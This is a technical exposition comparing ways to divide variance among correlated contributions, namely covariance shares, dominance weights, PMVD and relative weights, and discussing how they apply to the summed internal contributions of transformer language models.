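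### Negative shares in statistics and finance

Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), considers it indispensable that shares add up to the explained variance and that none is negative, and drops the Hoffman–Pratt measure because its shares can be negative. Pratt did not claim that importance could be negative. Thomas and colleagues explain that his derivation holds only if all the products are positive, and that a negative product marks a situation "too complex for a single measure". Pratt's axioms therefore don't justify the shares of contributions that oppose the total, which are common in networks. The Shapley argument covers these contributions because it puts no condition on signs.

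A second defence attributes large negative values to the data. *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, 1998) showed that they occur only when the predictors are multicollinear, meaning that some are nearly linear combinations of others. Least squares can then produce large coefficients with opposite signs. In one of the paper's examples, refitting the model with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, changed a share close to −1 into a small positive one, and the paper concluded that the negative importance had been false. This defence does not apply to networks, where the coefficients are known rather than estimated. Apart from sampling error in the choice of texts, even a large negative share in a network reflects real opposition in the data.

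Investment risk managers use the same formula to divide a portfolio's variance among its assets, and they accept negative values. A negative share marks a hedge, an asset that tends to gain when the rest of the portfolio loses. If a holding's share is −0.1, increasing the holding by 1% lowers the portfolio's standard deviation by about 0.1%.

Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, simulated 25 correlated risk factors. Three had negative covariances with the total, the largest equal to about −2% of the total variance. Two of these three had slightly positive estimated Shapley values for the standard deviation. Whether a factor counts as a hedge can therefore depend on whether the researcher divides up the variance or the standard deviation.

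*A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives a similar interpretation for regression, that removing the effect of a predictor with a negative share would increase the variance of the outcome. This follows from

Var(y − x) = Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y) + Var(x)

If Cov(x, y) is negative, both changes on the right increase the variance. But removing x also increases the variance if the covariance is positive and less than half of Var(x), so a contribution can reduce the variance of the total even when its share is positive.

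Requiring non-negative shares makes sense when measuring how much information each predictor provides, because adding a predictor can't make the best fit worse. But a network's state, like a portfolio, is a sum of parts with fixed coefficients, and some parts reduce the variation that others create. Setting their negative shares to zero would hide that reduction.

### A share of zero

A contribution can affect the total but have a covariance share of zero because it is uncorrelated with the total. Suppose x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. Their covariance is −0.5 × 2 × 1 = −1, so the total y = x₁ + x₂ has variance 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. The covariance of x₁ with y is 4 − 1 = 3, and that of x₂ with y is 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing each by the variance of y gives shares of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

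Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, defines three other simple measures besides Hoffman–Pratt. In this example they give:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| own variance divided by variance of y (squared standardised coefficient) | 133% | 33% | 167% |
| squared correlation with y | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| gain in R² when added last | 100% | 25% | 125% |
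| covariance share | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the covariance shares add up to 100%. But even with the best coefficient, x₁ alone reproduces only 75% of the variance of y, and x₂ supplies the other 25%. Psychologists call a predictor like x₂ a suppressor. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the target can improve a prediction because it correlates with other predictors.

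Eight inputs are enough to show how this works:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| y | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The value of x₂ depends only on whether an input is in the first or second half. x₁ contains the same difference between halves with the opposite sign, so adding x₂ cancels it. For example, inputs 1 and 5 both total 3, but without x₂ their totals would be 2 and 4.

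Grömping separately requires that any predictor with a nonzero coefficient get a nonzero share, and notes that the Hoffman–Pratt measure can violate this requirement in this situation. Zero is still a sensible share of the variation in y, because x₂ and y have zero covariance. Adding x₂ first creates a variance of 1, and adding it last lowers the variance from 4 to 3, so its average effect is zero. The share also passes continuously through zero as the correlation changes, since a correlation of −0.4 would give x₂ a share of 6% and a correlation of −0.6 would give it −8%.

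Removing x₂ would raise the variance of the total from 3 to 4 and bring back a distinction that the network had erased. A covariance share near zero is therefore not a sound reason to delete a contribution.

A contribution that exactly cancels another can still have a large share, depending on the rest of the sum. In an example by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, three of four contributions are identical and the fourth is the negative of each. The fourth cancels any one of the others, but its share is −50%, and each of the others has 50%.

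### Does variance mark importance?

The covariance share divides up variance, so it can identify the important contributions only if variance matters to the network. Salfati tested this with GPT-2's smallest version, which has 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP, and states with 768 coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the data vary along them. After block 3, just 2 of the 768 directions contained 90% of the variance. Salfati then kept only the top directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text:

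| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

The model was badly damaged even when it kept 99% of the variance. The test used only 16 held-out samples, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much. Errors from the six blocks may have compounded, so discarding 1% of the variance at a single depth would probably do less harm.

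Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions in Mistral 7B, those with the most variance at block 15 and those most correlated with the output of the last block. The sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so variance hardly helped to find the most correlated directions. The high-variance directions were still useful for prediction, since the most correlated directions predicted the last block's output with an R² only 23% higher.

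Salfati proposes that the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added a little random noise along each direction and recorded the change in the next token's log-probability. Sensitivity was about equal in all 768 directions. If the sensitivities are equal, the formula implies that importance is as concentrated as variance, and keeping only 64 directions should do little harm. Salfati concludes the opposite, that importance is spread broadly.

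One possible explanation, which Salfati did not test, is that most of the variance comes from a few unusual tokens. The samples used to find the directions were 256 tokens long, and the first token of a text often has massive activations. If its vector were 50 times as long as each of the others, it would account for 2,500 of every 2,755 units of squared length, or 91%. Discarding 1% of the total could then remove about 11% of the other 255 tokens' squared length. The 99% in the table would then mostly reflect the first token, while perplexity depends on the predictions at all positions.

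### Reweighting directions and tokens

The same concentration affects covariance shares. For any set of perpendicular directions, a vector contribution's share is the average of its shares in each direction, weighted by the variance of o in that direction. If two directions contain 90% of the variance, they get 90% of the weight.

Researchers can choose other weights. If w_d is the weight of direction d, and v_d and o_d are the components of v and o along it, then

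weighted share(v) = Σ w_d Cov(v_d, o_d) / Σ w_d Var(o_d)

These shares still add to 1, and merging contributions still adds them. But the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a contribution p supplies all the variation in GPT-2's top two directions and a contribution q supplies all the variation in the other 766:

| Weights | Share of p | Share of q |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 90% | 10% |
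| ten times as large for the 766 directions | 47% | 53% |
| 1 divided by the variance of each direction | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Pratt's axioms don't determine which row is right. They concern a single target y, for which units make no difference, whereas a vector has a separate target in every direction, and someone has to choose their weights. Dividing by the variance treats all directions as equally important, including those in which the state barely varies and the network may not use the variation. Weighting by sensitivity is better justified because it accounts for how the rest of the network uses each direction, but Salfati's sensitivities are nearly equal, so they would change the shares very little.

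If a few very long token vectors cause the concentration, reweighting tokens makes more sense than reweighting directions. A researcher can divide every contribution by its token's frozen normalisation divisor before computing the covariances. With RMSNorm, this gives every token's state almost exactly the same length before the learned weights are applied. A first token that had supplied 91% of the squared length would then supply 1/256 of it.

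## Dominance weights and averaging over orderings

The covariance share uses contributions exactly as the network adds them. Statisticians who object to its negative values usually prefer to divide R² among the predictors, refitting the coefficients for every set of predictors. Adding a predictor then never lowers R², but how much it raises R² depends on which predictors are already in the set.

The suppressor example shows this with two contributions, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1, whose correlation is −0.5. Their total is y:

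| Order of entry | Gain in R² from x₁ | Gain in R² from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| average | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The last row is the remedy that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in a 1980 textbook, and statisticians often call it LMG after their initials. Kruskal made the idea widely known in 1987, although Grömping notes that Kruskal mainly recommended a variant whose shares don't add up to R². For n contributions, the dominance weight of v is

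dominance weight(v) = (1/n!) Σ [R²(S with v) − R²(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and S is the set of contributions that enter before v. The gains in each order add up to the R² of the full set, so the averages do too. Each average is a Shapley value of R², as Stufken pointed out in 1992. By 2001, other researchers had reinvented the method as hierarchical partitioning, dominance analysis and Shapley value regression.

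With two contributions, the dominance weight differs from the covariance share by one term. If ρ is their correlation, then

dominance weight(x₁) = covariance share(x₁) + ρ² [Var(x₂) − Var(x₁)] / [2 Var(y)]

The extra term moves credit from the contribution with the larger variance to the one with the smaller variance. In the example it moves 0.25 × 3/6 = 0.125, which changes the shares from 1 and 0 to 0.875 and 0.125. Grömping defends this as a precaution for when the data can't show which of two correlated predictors is responsible for an effect.

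### Predictors with a coefficient of zero

Suppose instead that y equals x₁, and that x₂ has a coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.5 with x₁. Then x₂ reproduces 25% of the variance of y when it enters first and adds nothing when it enters last. The dominance weights are 0.875 for x₁ and 0.125 for x₂, the same as when x₂ was part of the total.

Feldman considered a predictor with a zero coefficient spurious and required its share to be zero, which is called the exclusion requirement. The covariance share meets this requirement, but Feldman also wanted to rule out negative shares, which it can give. The proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which Feldman introduced in 2005, averages the same gains but gives some orders more weight. After each step except the last, it divides 1 by the R² still to be gained, and it weights the order in proportion to the product of these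 numbers. Orders that capture most of the variance early therefore get the most weight. As a predictor's coefficient shrinks to zero, all the weight shifts to the orders in which it enters last, where it adds nothing.

In the suppressor example, the missing R² after the first step is 0.25 if x₁ enters first and 1 if x₂ does, so the two orders get weights in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. The share of x₁ is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and that of x₂ is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2.

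Changing the correlation while keeping the variances at 4 and 1 shows how the three measures differ. The table gives the share of x₁:

| Correlation | Covariance share | Dominance weight | PMVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 66% | 80% |
| almost 1 | 67% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, x₁ is almost exactly 2x₂, so the total is about 3x₂ and x₁ supplies two thirds of it. Only the covariance share gives that answer. The dominance weights are equal because either contribution could reproduce the total alone. With two predictors, PMVD divides the total in proportion to their variances and ignores their correlation, but with more predictors it takes correlation into account.

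Grömping uses two causal models to explain why she rejects exclusion as a general requirement. In the first, X₁ affects the outcome only by changing X₂ and X₃, which affect it directly. A regression on all three gives X₁ a coefficient of zero because X₂ and X₃ already account for its influence, but changing X₁ would still change the outcome. In the second, X₂ affects X₁, but X₁ doesn't affect the outcome, so a share of zero is reasonable. The same regression fits both models, so a coefficient of zero doesn't show that a predictor is unimportant.

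An attention head can be in the first position, since its main effect may come through later layers that use its output. But Grömping's argument for spreading credit is weaker for a network than for a survey, because it depends on not knowing the causal structure. Researchers know that structure in a transformer, where later layers can't affect earlier ones, and can test an early head's influence by changing its output.

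Another drawback of PMVD is its sampling error. In Grömping's simulations with four predictors, PMVD estimates varied distinctly more than dominance weights when the predictors were positively correlated. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, recommends dominance weights for explanation and PMVD for prediction, where a predictor with a zero coefficient is useless.

### Swiss fertility and three kinds of dominance

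Grömping's 2015 review compares the measures on data from 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. The target is an index of fertility. The predictors are the percentage of men working in agriculture, the percentage of army recruits with the best mark in an examination, the percentage of recruits with more than the minimum education, the percentage of Catholics, and infant mortality. Together they have an R² of 50.2%. The table divides this explained part, in percent:

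| Measure | Agriculture | Examination | Education | Catholic | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain in R², entering from left to right | 11.5 | 72.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| gain in R², entering from right to left | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73.8 | 19.6 | 0.5 |
| dominance weight | 6.1 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| covariance share (Hoffman–Pratt) | 6.9 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| PMVD | 4.8 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

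Examination gets 72.5% if it enters before Education and 2.6% if it enters after. Each alone reproduces a little over 40% of the variance in fertility, but all five predictors together reproduce only 50.2%, so the two overlap heavily. Dominance weights give Examination much of the credit for this overlap. PMVD and the covariance share give most of it to Education, which has the larger coefficient in the full model.

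An average can hide such reversals, and Budescu's dominance analysis (1993), which Azen and Budescu later extended, is a way to look for them. It compares predictors in pairs and distinguishes three kinds of dominance:

- **Complete dominance:** predictor i adds at least as much R² as predictor j to every possible subset of the other predictors. *Revenue-based Attribution Modeling for Online Advertising* (2017) gives this definition formally.
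- **Conditional dominance:** the average gain from i is at least as large as that from j at every model size, that is, when each enters first, when each enters second, and so on.
- **General dominance:** the dominance weight of i is at least as large as that of j.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. The reverse doesn't hold. In the Swiss data, for example, Catholic generally dominates Agriculture, with 8.5% against 6.1%, and reproduces more variance when each is the only predictor. But Agriculture adds more when each enters last, so neither dominates the other conditionally or completely.

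Budescu's general dominance averages a predictor's contribution within each model size and then across sizes. This gives the same number as the LMG average over all orders, because each predictor is equally likely to enter at any position. Budescu's weights therefore equal Shapley's, although *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2023) describes them as different.

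Grömping advises against the most detailed form of dominance analysis, arguing that researchers would do better to improve a crude model than to analyse it in more detail. In the same review, Grömping predicts that statisticians will never agree on a single way to divide importance among correlated predictors.

### Refitting and fixed sums

The network adds the contributions with coefficients of 1, but refitting replaces those coefficients. A dominance weight therefore measures how well sets of contributions could reproduce the total, which can be very different from how the network produces it.

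To calculate dominance weights for the vectors a = (6, 1), b = (−5, 1) and c = (1, 2), treat the two coordinates as two observations and measure R² against a prediction of zero instead of against the mean, as Bell and colleagues do. For a single vector v, R² is then (v·o)² / (|v|²|o|²), the squared cosine between v and the summed output o = (2, 4):

| Set | Best fit to o | R² |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.43a | 0.35 |
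| b | −0.23b | 0.07 |
| c | 2c | 1 |
| a and b | 2a + 2b | 1 |
| a and c | 2c | 1 |
| b and c | 2c | 1 |

Vector a enters first in a third of the orders and gains 0.35. It enters second, after b, in a sixth of them and gains 0.93. In the other half it gains nothing. Its dominance weight is therefore 0.35/3 + 0.93/6 = 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.13 for b and 0.60 for c.

The dominance weights rank the vectors differently from the projection shares, which were 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and they hide that b opposes the output. When b enters first, its credit comes from a coefficient of −0.23, which reverses its direction. When b enters after a, the fit doubles both vectors.

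In fact, the actual sizes and signs of the contributions have no effect on the weights as long as the total stays the same. Since a + b = c, many combinations of these three vectors add up to o:

| Contributions to the sum | Projection shares | Dominance weights |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.80, −0.30, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.13, 0.60 |
| 1.9a, 1.9b, 0.1c | 1.52, −0.57, 0.05 | 0.27, 0.13, 0.60 |
| −a, −b, 3c | −0.80, 0.30, 1.50 | 0.27, 0.13, 0.60 |

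In the second row, the third contribution has a length of only 0.22 and supplies 5% of the output, yet it gets 60% of the credit. In the third row, the second contribution supports the output instead of opposing it, yet its weight is still 0.13. This is a serious defect in a measure of what each contribution supplies, but the method suits questions about redundancy. For example, an engineer who removes some heads and rescales the others needs to know how well the remaining heads can reproduce the total.

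Dominance weights also depend on grouping. If a and b enter as a single vector, that vector is a second copy of c, and each copy gets 0.5. As separate vectors, a and b got 0.40 in total. The weights can change even if the group keeps the same number of members. For example, replacing a and b with two combinations of them, (2, 4) and (−4, 2), lowers the weight of c from 0.60 to 0.50. Coleman lists insensitivity to such replacements as a property of LMG, but Grömping attributes it only to the Hoffman–Pratt measure, and this example supports Grömping. LMG has the property only if the whole group enters in one step, because a group's R² depends only on which vectors can be made by combining its members.

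Avoiding refitting isn't enough to solve the problem. Redell (2019), in *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models*, fits a model once, subtracts each feature's part from the predictions, and gives the feature more credit for a larger relative increase in error variance. A network's contributions add up to the total with no error, so the original error variance is zero and any increase is infinite relative to it. Under Redell's formula, every contribution that varies at all would get the same share.

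### Saturation

In the three-vector example, c reaches an R² of 1 alone because it happens to point along o. Any two of the vectors would reach 1 whatever the total was, because two vectors that don't lie on one line can be combined to make any vector in the plane. In general, d linearly independent vectors can be combined to make any vector with d coordinates. So if a state has d coordinates, R² is 1 once d linearly independent contributions have entered, and later ones add nothing.

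R² also rises by chance before that point. On average, k random directions reproduce a fraction k/d of the squared length of an unrelated d-dimensional vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and its internal state has 4,096 coordinates, so 1,024 random vectors would reach an R² of about 0.25 for an unrelated state.

Saturation comes much sooner within a single head. Each head in this model computes only 128 numbers per token, which its output matrix expands to 4,096. All its projected value vectors therefore lie in a 128-dimensional space, and any 128 independent ones can reproduce its output exactly. In a text of 1,000 tokens, at least 872 would add nothing in any given order, so a token's dominance weight would depend on the orders in which it entered early.

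Subtracting the mean of the coordinates makes this slightly worse, because it removes one dimension. In the three-vector example, only one dimension would be left, so each vector alone would reach an R² of 1, and all three would get a weight of one third.

The best remedy is to take observations from many inputs, as the covariance share does. Bell and colleagues require at least as many observations as predictors, and 100,000 tokens are easily enough for 1,024 heads. But more data don't recover the network's own coefficients. If one head's output is always exactly twice another's, their dominance weights are equal however many texts the researcher uses.

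Another option is ridge regression, which Bell and colleagues also support. Its penalty would discourage scaling up a tiny contribution until it reproduced the total. The weights would then depend on the strength of the penalty, which the researcher has to choose.

Measuring R² on new data would expose fits that succeed by chance, but the weights could then be negative. In an example by Bell and colleagues with three features and 50 training observations, the third feature has almost no true effect. Alone, it predicts new data worse than a constant zero does, with an R² of −0.43, and its Shapley value is −0.14. The other two features have Shapley values of 0.59 and 0.47.

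### Computing the averages

A predictor's gain in R² depends only on which predictors come before it, so an exact calculation needs the R² of each of the 2ᵖ subsets of p predictors instead of a separate calculation for each order. Ten predictors have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. An exact calculation is infeasible for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

PMVD is harder to compute because its weights differ between orders that share the same predecessors. Coleman gives a recursion that needs only 2ᵖ values of R², but as printed it gives 1 and 0 for the suppressor example instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Replacing each subset's R² with the drop in the full model's R² when that subset is removed gives the correct values.

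Sampling works well for dominance weights. Bell and colleagues draw orders at random and average the gains. They first compress the data to a table about as wide as the number of predictors, so the number of observations no longer affects how long each order takes. A single matrix factorisation then gives the fits for every step of an order with about as much computation as one regression. With 100 predictors and 100,000 observations, their method took 67 milliseconds per order, compared with 33 seconds for separate regressions. They also applied it to 1,000 predictors and a million observations, about the size of a problem with all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

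Sampling each order together with its reverse can often more than halve the number of samples needed, though this helps little when the predictors are strongly correlated. For the projection and covariance shares, one such pair gives the exact average. With refitting, a contribution's gain depends in a more complicated way on the contributions before it, so the average needs many orders.

### Vectors and other targets

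R² was designed for a single number, and a state is a vector. Azen and Budescu extended dominance analysis to several targets in 2006. For a sum of vectors, the main choice is how much freedom to allow in refitting:

- One coefficient per contribution, the same for all coordinates. A contribution can become longer or shorter or turn round, but it stays on the same line.
- One coefficient per contribution and coordinate. The overall R² is then the average of the coordinates' values weighted by their variances, and the dominance weights average in the same way. But a contribution can change direction, and the result depends on the choice of coordinate axes.
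- A whole matrix per contribution. A contribution then gets credit for everything that a linear map can compute from it, including parts of the total that other components wrote.

The first is closest to what the network does, since it changes only the coefficients. It needs only the covariances between contributions, summed over the coordinates.

Shapley effects are a more general version that doesn't rely on linear regression. Owen introduced them in 2014 for computer models with uncertain inputs, and Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) describe them in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*. The worth of a set of inputs is the fraction of the output's variance explained by the best possible prediction from those inputs, linear or not. The effects add up to 1 and are never negative, even if the inputs are correlated.

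This version would give each of a network's n contributions the same share, 1/n. A contribution with 4,096 coordinates is likely to be different for every text, so anyone who knew it could in principle identify the text and work out the whole state. Each contribution alone would then have the maximum worth of 1.

Researchers may also want to explain a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model chooses a particular word. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, extend the method to models for such outcomes and for counts. They replace R² by a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

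R²(KL) = 1 − K(data, fitted model) / K(data, model with only a constant)

For ordinary linear regression this equals R². It is 0 for a model without predictors and 1 for a model that fits every observation perfectly, and it never falls when a predictor is added. Because of these properties, a predictor's Shapley value shows its importance both relative to the other predictors and in absolute terms. In a model of how often people visit a doctor, for example, days of reduced activity account for 57% of what the model explains, but only 12.5% of the total uncertainty in the data.

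Acemoglu and colleagues show that an unsuitable measure of fit can distort the second figure. With McFadden's R², a popular alternative, the same predictor gets only 8.8%, because in this example that measure can't reach 1 even for a perfect fit, though the ranking of the predictors stays the same.

Applied to a network, this method would divide up the fit of a new regression that predicts the model's choice from its contributions. That regression would have its own coefficients, so the objection to refitting would apply here too.

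### Use on transformers

No published study appears to have applied dominance analysis to the vectors that a transformer adds together, but a few recent papers average over orders for related purposes. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) divides a signal measured in transformers among four correlated control variables, including the model's confidence and the entropy of its output scores. Over all 24 orders, the four account for about 67% of the signal. The amount each variable adds depends heavily on the order, ranging from −2% to 26% for confidence and from 5% to 36% for entropy.

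*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average over orders of attention heads. The heads are inputs to a separate classifier, so the Shapley values divide up that classifier's predictions rather than the network's internal state.

The closest relative is Cunningham and Muça Cirone's test of how well attention weight, relative length and cosine reproduce the projection share in Llama 3.1 8B. They reported R² for each factor and each pair but did not average over orders. Their figures are enough to do so, since all three factors together reproduce the share exactly:

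| Factor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 15.5% | 70.7% |
| relative length | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| cosine | 65.9% | 21.7% |

For later tokens, the attention weight gets most of the credit, although its R² alone was only 0.449. Its share is large because length and cosine together reproduce almost nothing without it. These averages divide credit among the factors of a product, not among vectors in a sum, and each fit uses the product of its factors instead of giving each factor its own coefficient. Adding a factor can therefore make a fit worse. For later tokens, adding length to cosine lowers R² from 0.028 to 0.021.

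## Relative weights from uncorrelated stand-ins

Dominance weights take so much computation because the predictors are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, each one's squared correlation with the target would be its share of R², whatever the order of entry. The relative weights method therefore replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins, divides R² among them, and carries the shares back to the original predictors. *Relative Weights Analysis is a "Grey Box" Relative Importance Algorithm* (Howardson, 2021) points out that this method needs one matrix factorisation, whereas an exact dominance analysis of p predictors needs 2ᵖ regressions.

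### The closest uncorrelated variables

Let X be a table with one column per predictor and one row per observation, where every column has mean 0 and length 1. The matrix of the predictors' correlations is then R = XᵀX (a different quantity from R²). The stand-ins are the columns of

Z = X R^(−1/2)

R^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives R when multiplied by itself, and R^(−1/2) is its inverse. The stand-ins are uncorrelated because ZᵀZ = R^(−1/2) R R^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix.

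Infinitely many other sets of uncorrelated variables, such as the principal components, carry the same information as X. R. M. Johnson proved in 1966 that, of all these sets, the columns of Z have the smallest total squared distance from the original predictors. Those columns also don't depend on the order of the predictors.

The entry λᵢⱼ of R^(1/2) is the correlation between predictor i and stand-in j. The squares of these entries add up to 1 in every row and every column. If r is the list of the predictors' correlations with the target, then c = R^(−1/2) r is the list of the stand-ins' correlations with the target, and the squares of c₁ to cₚ add up to R².

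### Three ways to carry the shares back

Gibson proposed in 1962 giving each predictor the share of its own stand-in, cⱼ². According to Grömping, Gibson hoped to settle the argument between Hoffman and Ward over the covariance share. Zuber and Strimmer (2011), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, arrived at the same shares while looking for a way to rank genes. They called each cⱼ a CAR score, short for correlation-adjusted correlation.

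A stand-in can differ a good deal from its original, so in 1978 Green, Carroll and DeSarbo added a step that regresses each stand-in on all the original predictors and divides its share among them in proportion to the squared coefficients. But the original predictors are correlated, so their squared coefficients are no better as shares here than in any other regression, an objection Fabbris was among the first to raise.

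Fabbris, Genizi (1993) and J. W. Johnson (2000) each proposed dividing by squared correlations instead:

relative weight(xᵢ) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ² cⱼ²

In the suppressor example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.5, and their correlations with the total are 0.866 and 0. The calculation needs these squared correlations:

| | Stand-in for x₁ | Stand-in for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| with x₁ | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| with x₂ | 0.067 | 0.933 |
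| with the total | 0.933 | 0.067 |

The last row contains the squared CAR scores, so Gibson's method gives x₁ a share of 0.933 and x₂ a share of 0.067. The relative weight of x₁ is 0.933 × 0.933 + 0.067 × 0.067 = 0.875, and that of x₂ is 0.067 × 0.933 + 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.125. These are exactly the dominance weights. The method of Green and colleagues gives the same values, and differs from relative weights only when there are more than two predictors.

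Relative weights equal dominance weights for any two predictors. Both pairs add up to R², so it is enough to compare the differences within each pair. The dominance weights differ by r₁² − r₂², because x₁ gains r₁² if it enters first and R² − r₂² if it enters second, and the reverse holds for x₂. For the CAR scores, Zuber and Strimmer give

c₁² − c₂² = (β₁² − β₂²) √(1 − ρ²)

where β₁ and β₂ are the standardised coefficients and ρ is the correlation between the predictors. Carrying the shares back multiplies this difference by √(1 − ρ²) once more, which gives (β₁² − β₂²)(1 − ρ²). Since r₁ = β₁ + ρβ₂ and r₂ = β₂ + ρβ₁, this equals r₁² − r₂².

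Gibson's method, which omits the last step, can give strange results. *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares* (Shabuz and Garthwaite, 2019) gives an example in which two predictors with a correlation of 0.803 together reproduce the target perfectly. Gibson's method assigns 100% to the first and 0% to the second, although the first alone reproduces only 80% of the variance. Relative weights and dominance weights both assign 79.8% to the first and 20.2% to the second.

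### The 2014 criticism

Thomas, Zumbo, Kwan and Schweitzer published the proof for two predictors in 2014. In the same paper, they conceded that relative weights are often close to dominance weights, but called the method theoretically flawed and recommended that researchers stop using it.

The last step is disputed. Johnson justified it by regressing the original predictors on the stand-ins. That regression describes how the stand-ins make up each predictor, but the step depends on how the predictors make up each stand-in. Shabuz and Garthwaite prefer to treat the λᵢⱼ² as squared correlations, which have no direction. This removes the mismatch, but it doesn't explain why squared correlations should divide a stand-in among correlated predictors. The stand-ins were supposed to avoid this problem of dividing one variable among correlated others.

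Howardson similarly objects that relative weights, though quick to compute, have no clear statistical meaning. Howardson argues that psychologists who accept them have little reason to distrust other methods that are less clear but faster, such as ridge regression.

Defenders of relative weights rely on the results. Grömping replies that Johnson had offered the weights as an approximation and that Thomas and colleagues wrongly treated the derivation as a naive oversight, but still prefers dominance weights when they are feasible to compute. This position seems right. The criticism of the derivation is sound, but an approximation can be useful without a derivation if tests show where it works.

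Early tests favoured Johnson's weights, which were closer to dominance weights than those of Green and colleagues in 28 of 31 datasets. Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002), in *Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions*, tested eight methods in simulations and found that Budescu's and Johnson's identified the dominant predictor more often than the commonly used methods did.

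Shabuz and Garthwaite found a correlation of 0.999 between dominance weights and relative weights across five examples, but in one example the two ranked a predictor at opposite ends. Of the six predictors in that example, the first had the highest correlation with the target (0.805) but a coefficient of only 0.01. Dominance weights ranked it first, at 0.170, while relative weights ranked it last, at 0.137. The other five had similar weights, so small errors were enough to reverse the ranking.

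### When the approximation holds

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, tested the two steps separately by combining four ways of making uncorrelated variables with four ways of carrying the shares back to the original predictors. They used 3 to 10 predictors. For each number of predictors, they drew 1,000 or 2,500 sets of eigenvalues, built ten correlation matrices from each set, and generated 100 targets for each matrix, all with an R² of 0.8. Earlier simulations had covered only some of the possible correlations.

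The table compares the results with dominance weights, using the closest stand-ins throughout. It gives the typical error (root mean square), then Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| How the shares are carried back | 3 predictors | 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| each stand-in to its own predictor (CAR) | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.03 / 0.81 |
| squared coefficients (Green and colleagues) | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.84 |
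| squared correlations (relative weights) | 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.88 |
| dominance weights for each stand-in | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.90 |

The method in the last row is as slow as ordinary dominance analysis, so it serves only as a benchmark. Relative weights come close to its results. The errors look smaller with ten predictors partly because the average share is smaller, 0.08 instead of 0.27. The choice of stand-ins matters much more. With principal components as the stand-ins, the rankings from squared correlations had almost no relation to those from dominance weights.

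Relative weights have a systematic error, which Chang and Chen call the leveling problem. Each relative weight is an average of the stand-ins' shares, weighted by the λᵢⱼ². If all the predictors point in a similar direction, no predictor can be close to just one of the perpendicular stand-ins. The λᵢⱼ² then become nearly equal, and so do the averages, which gives strong predictors too little credit and weak ones too much.

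When multicollinearity was otherwise mild, Green and colleagues' method did better than relative weights once the largest eigenvalue of R exceeded about 1.5√p. Ten equally correlated predictors reach this point at a correlation of 0.42. In a study of job performance with seven predictors, dominance weights assigned the strongest predictor 21.3% of the explained variance, relative weights assigned it 19.1%, and Green and colleagues' method assigned it 22.5%.

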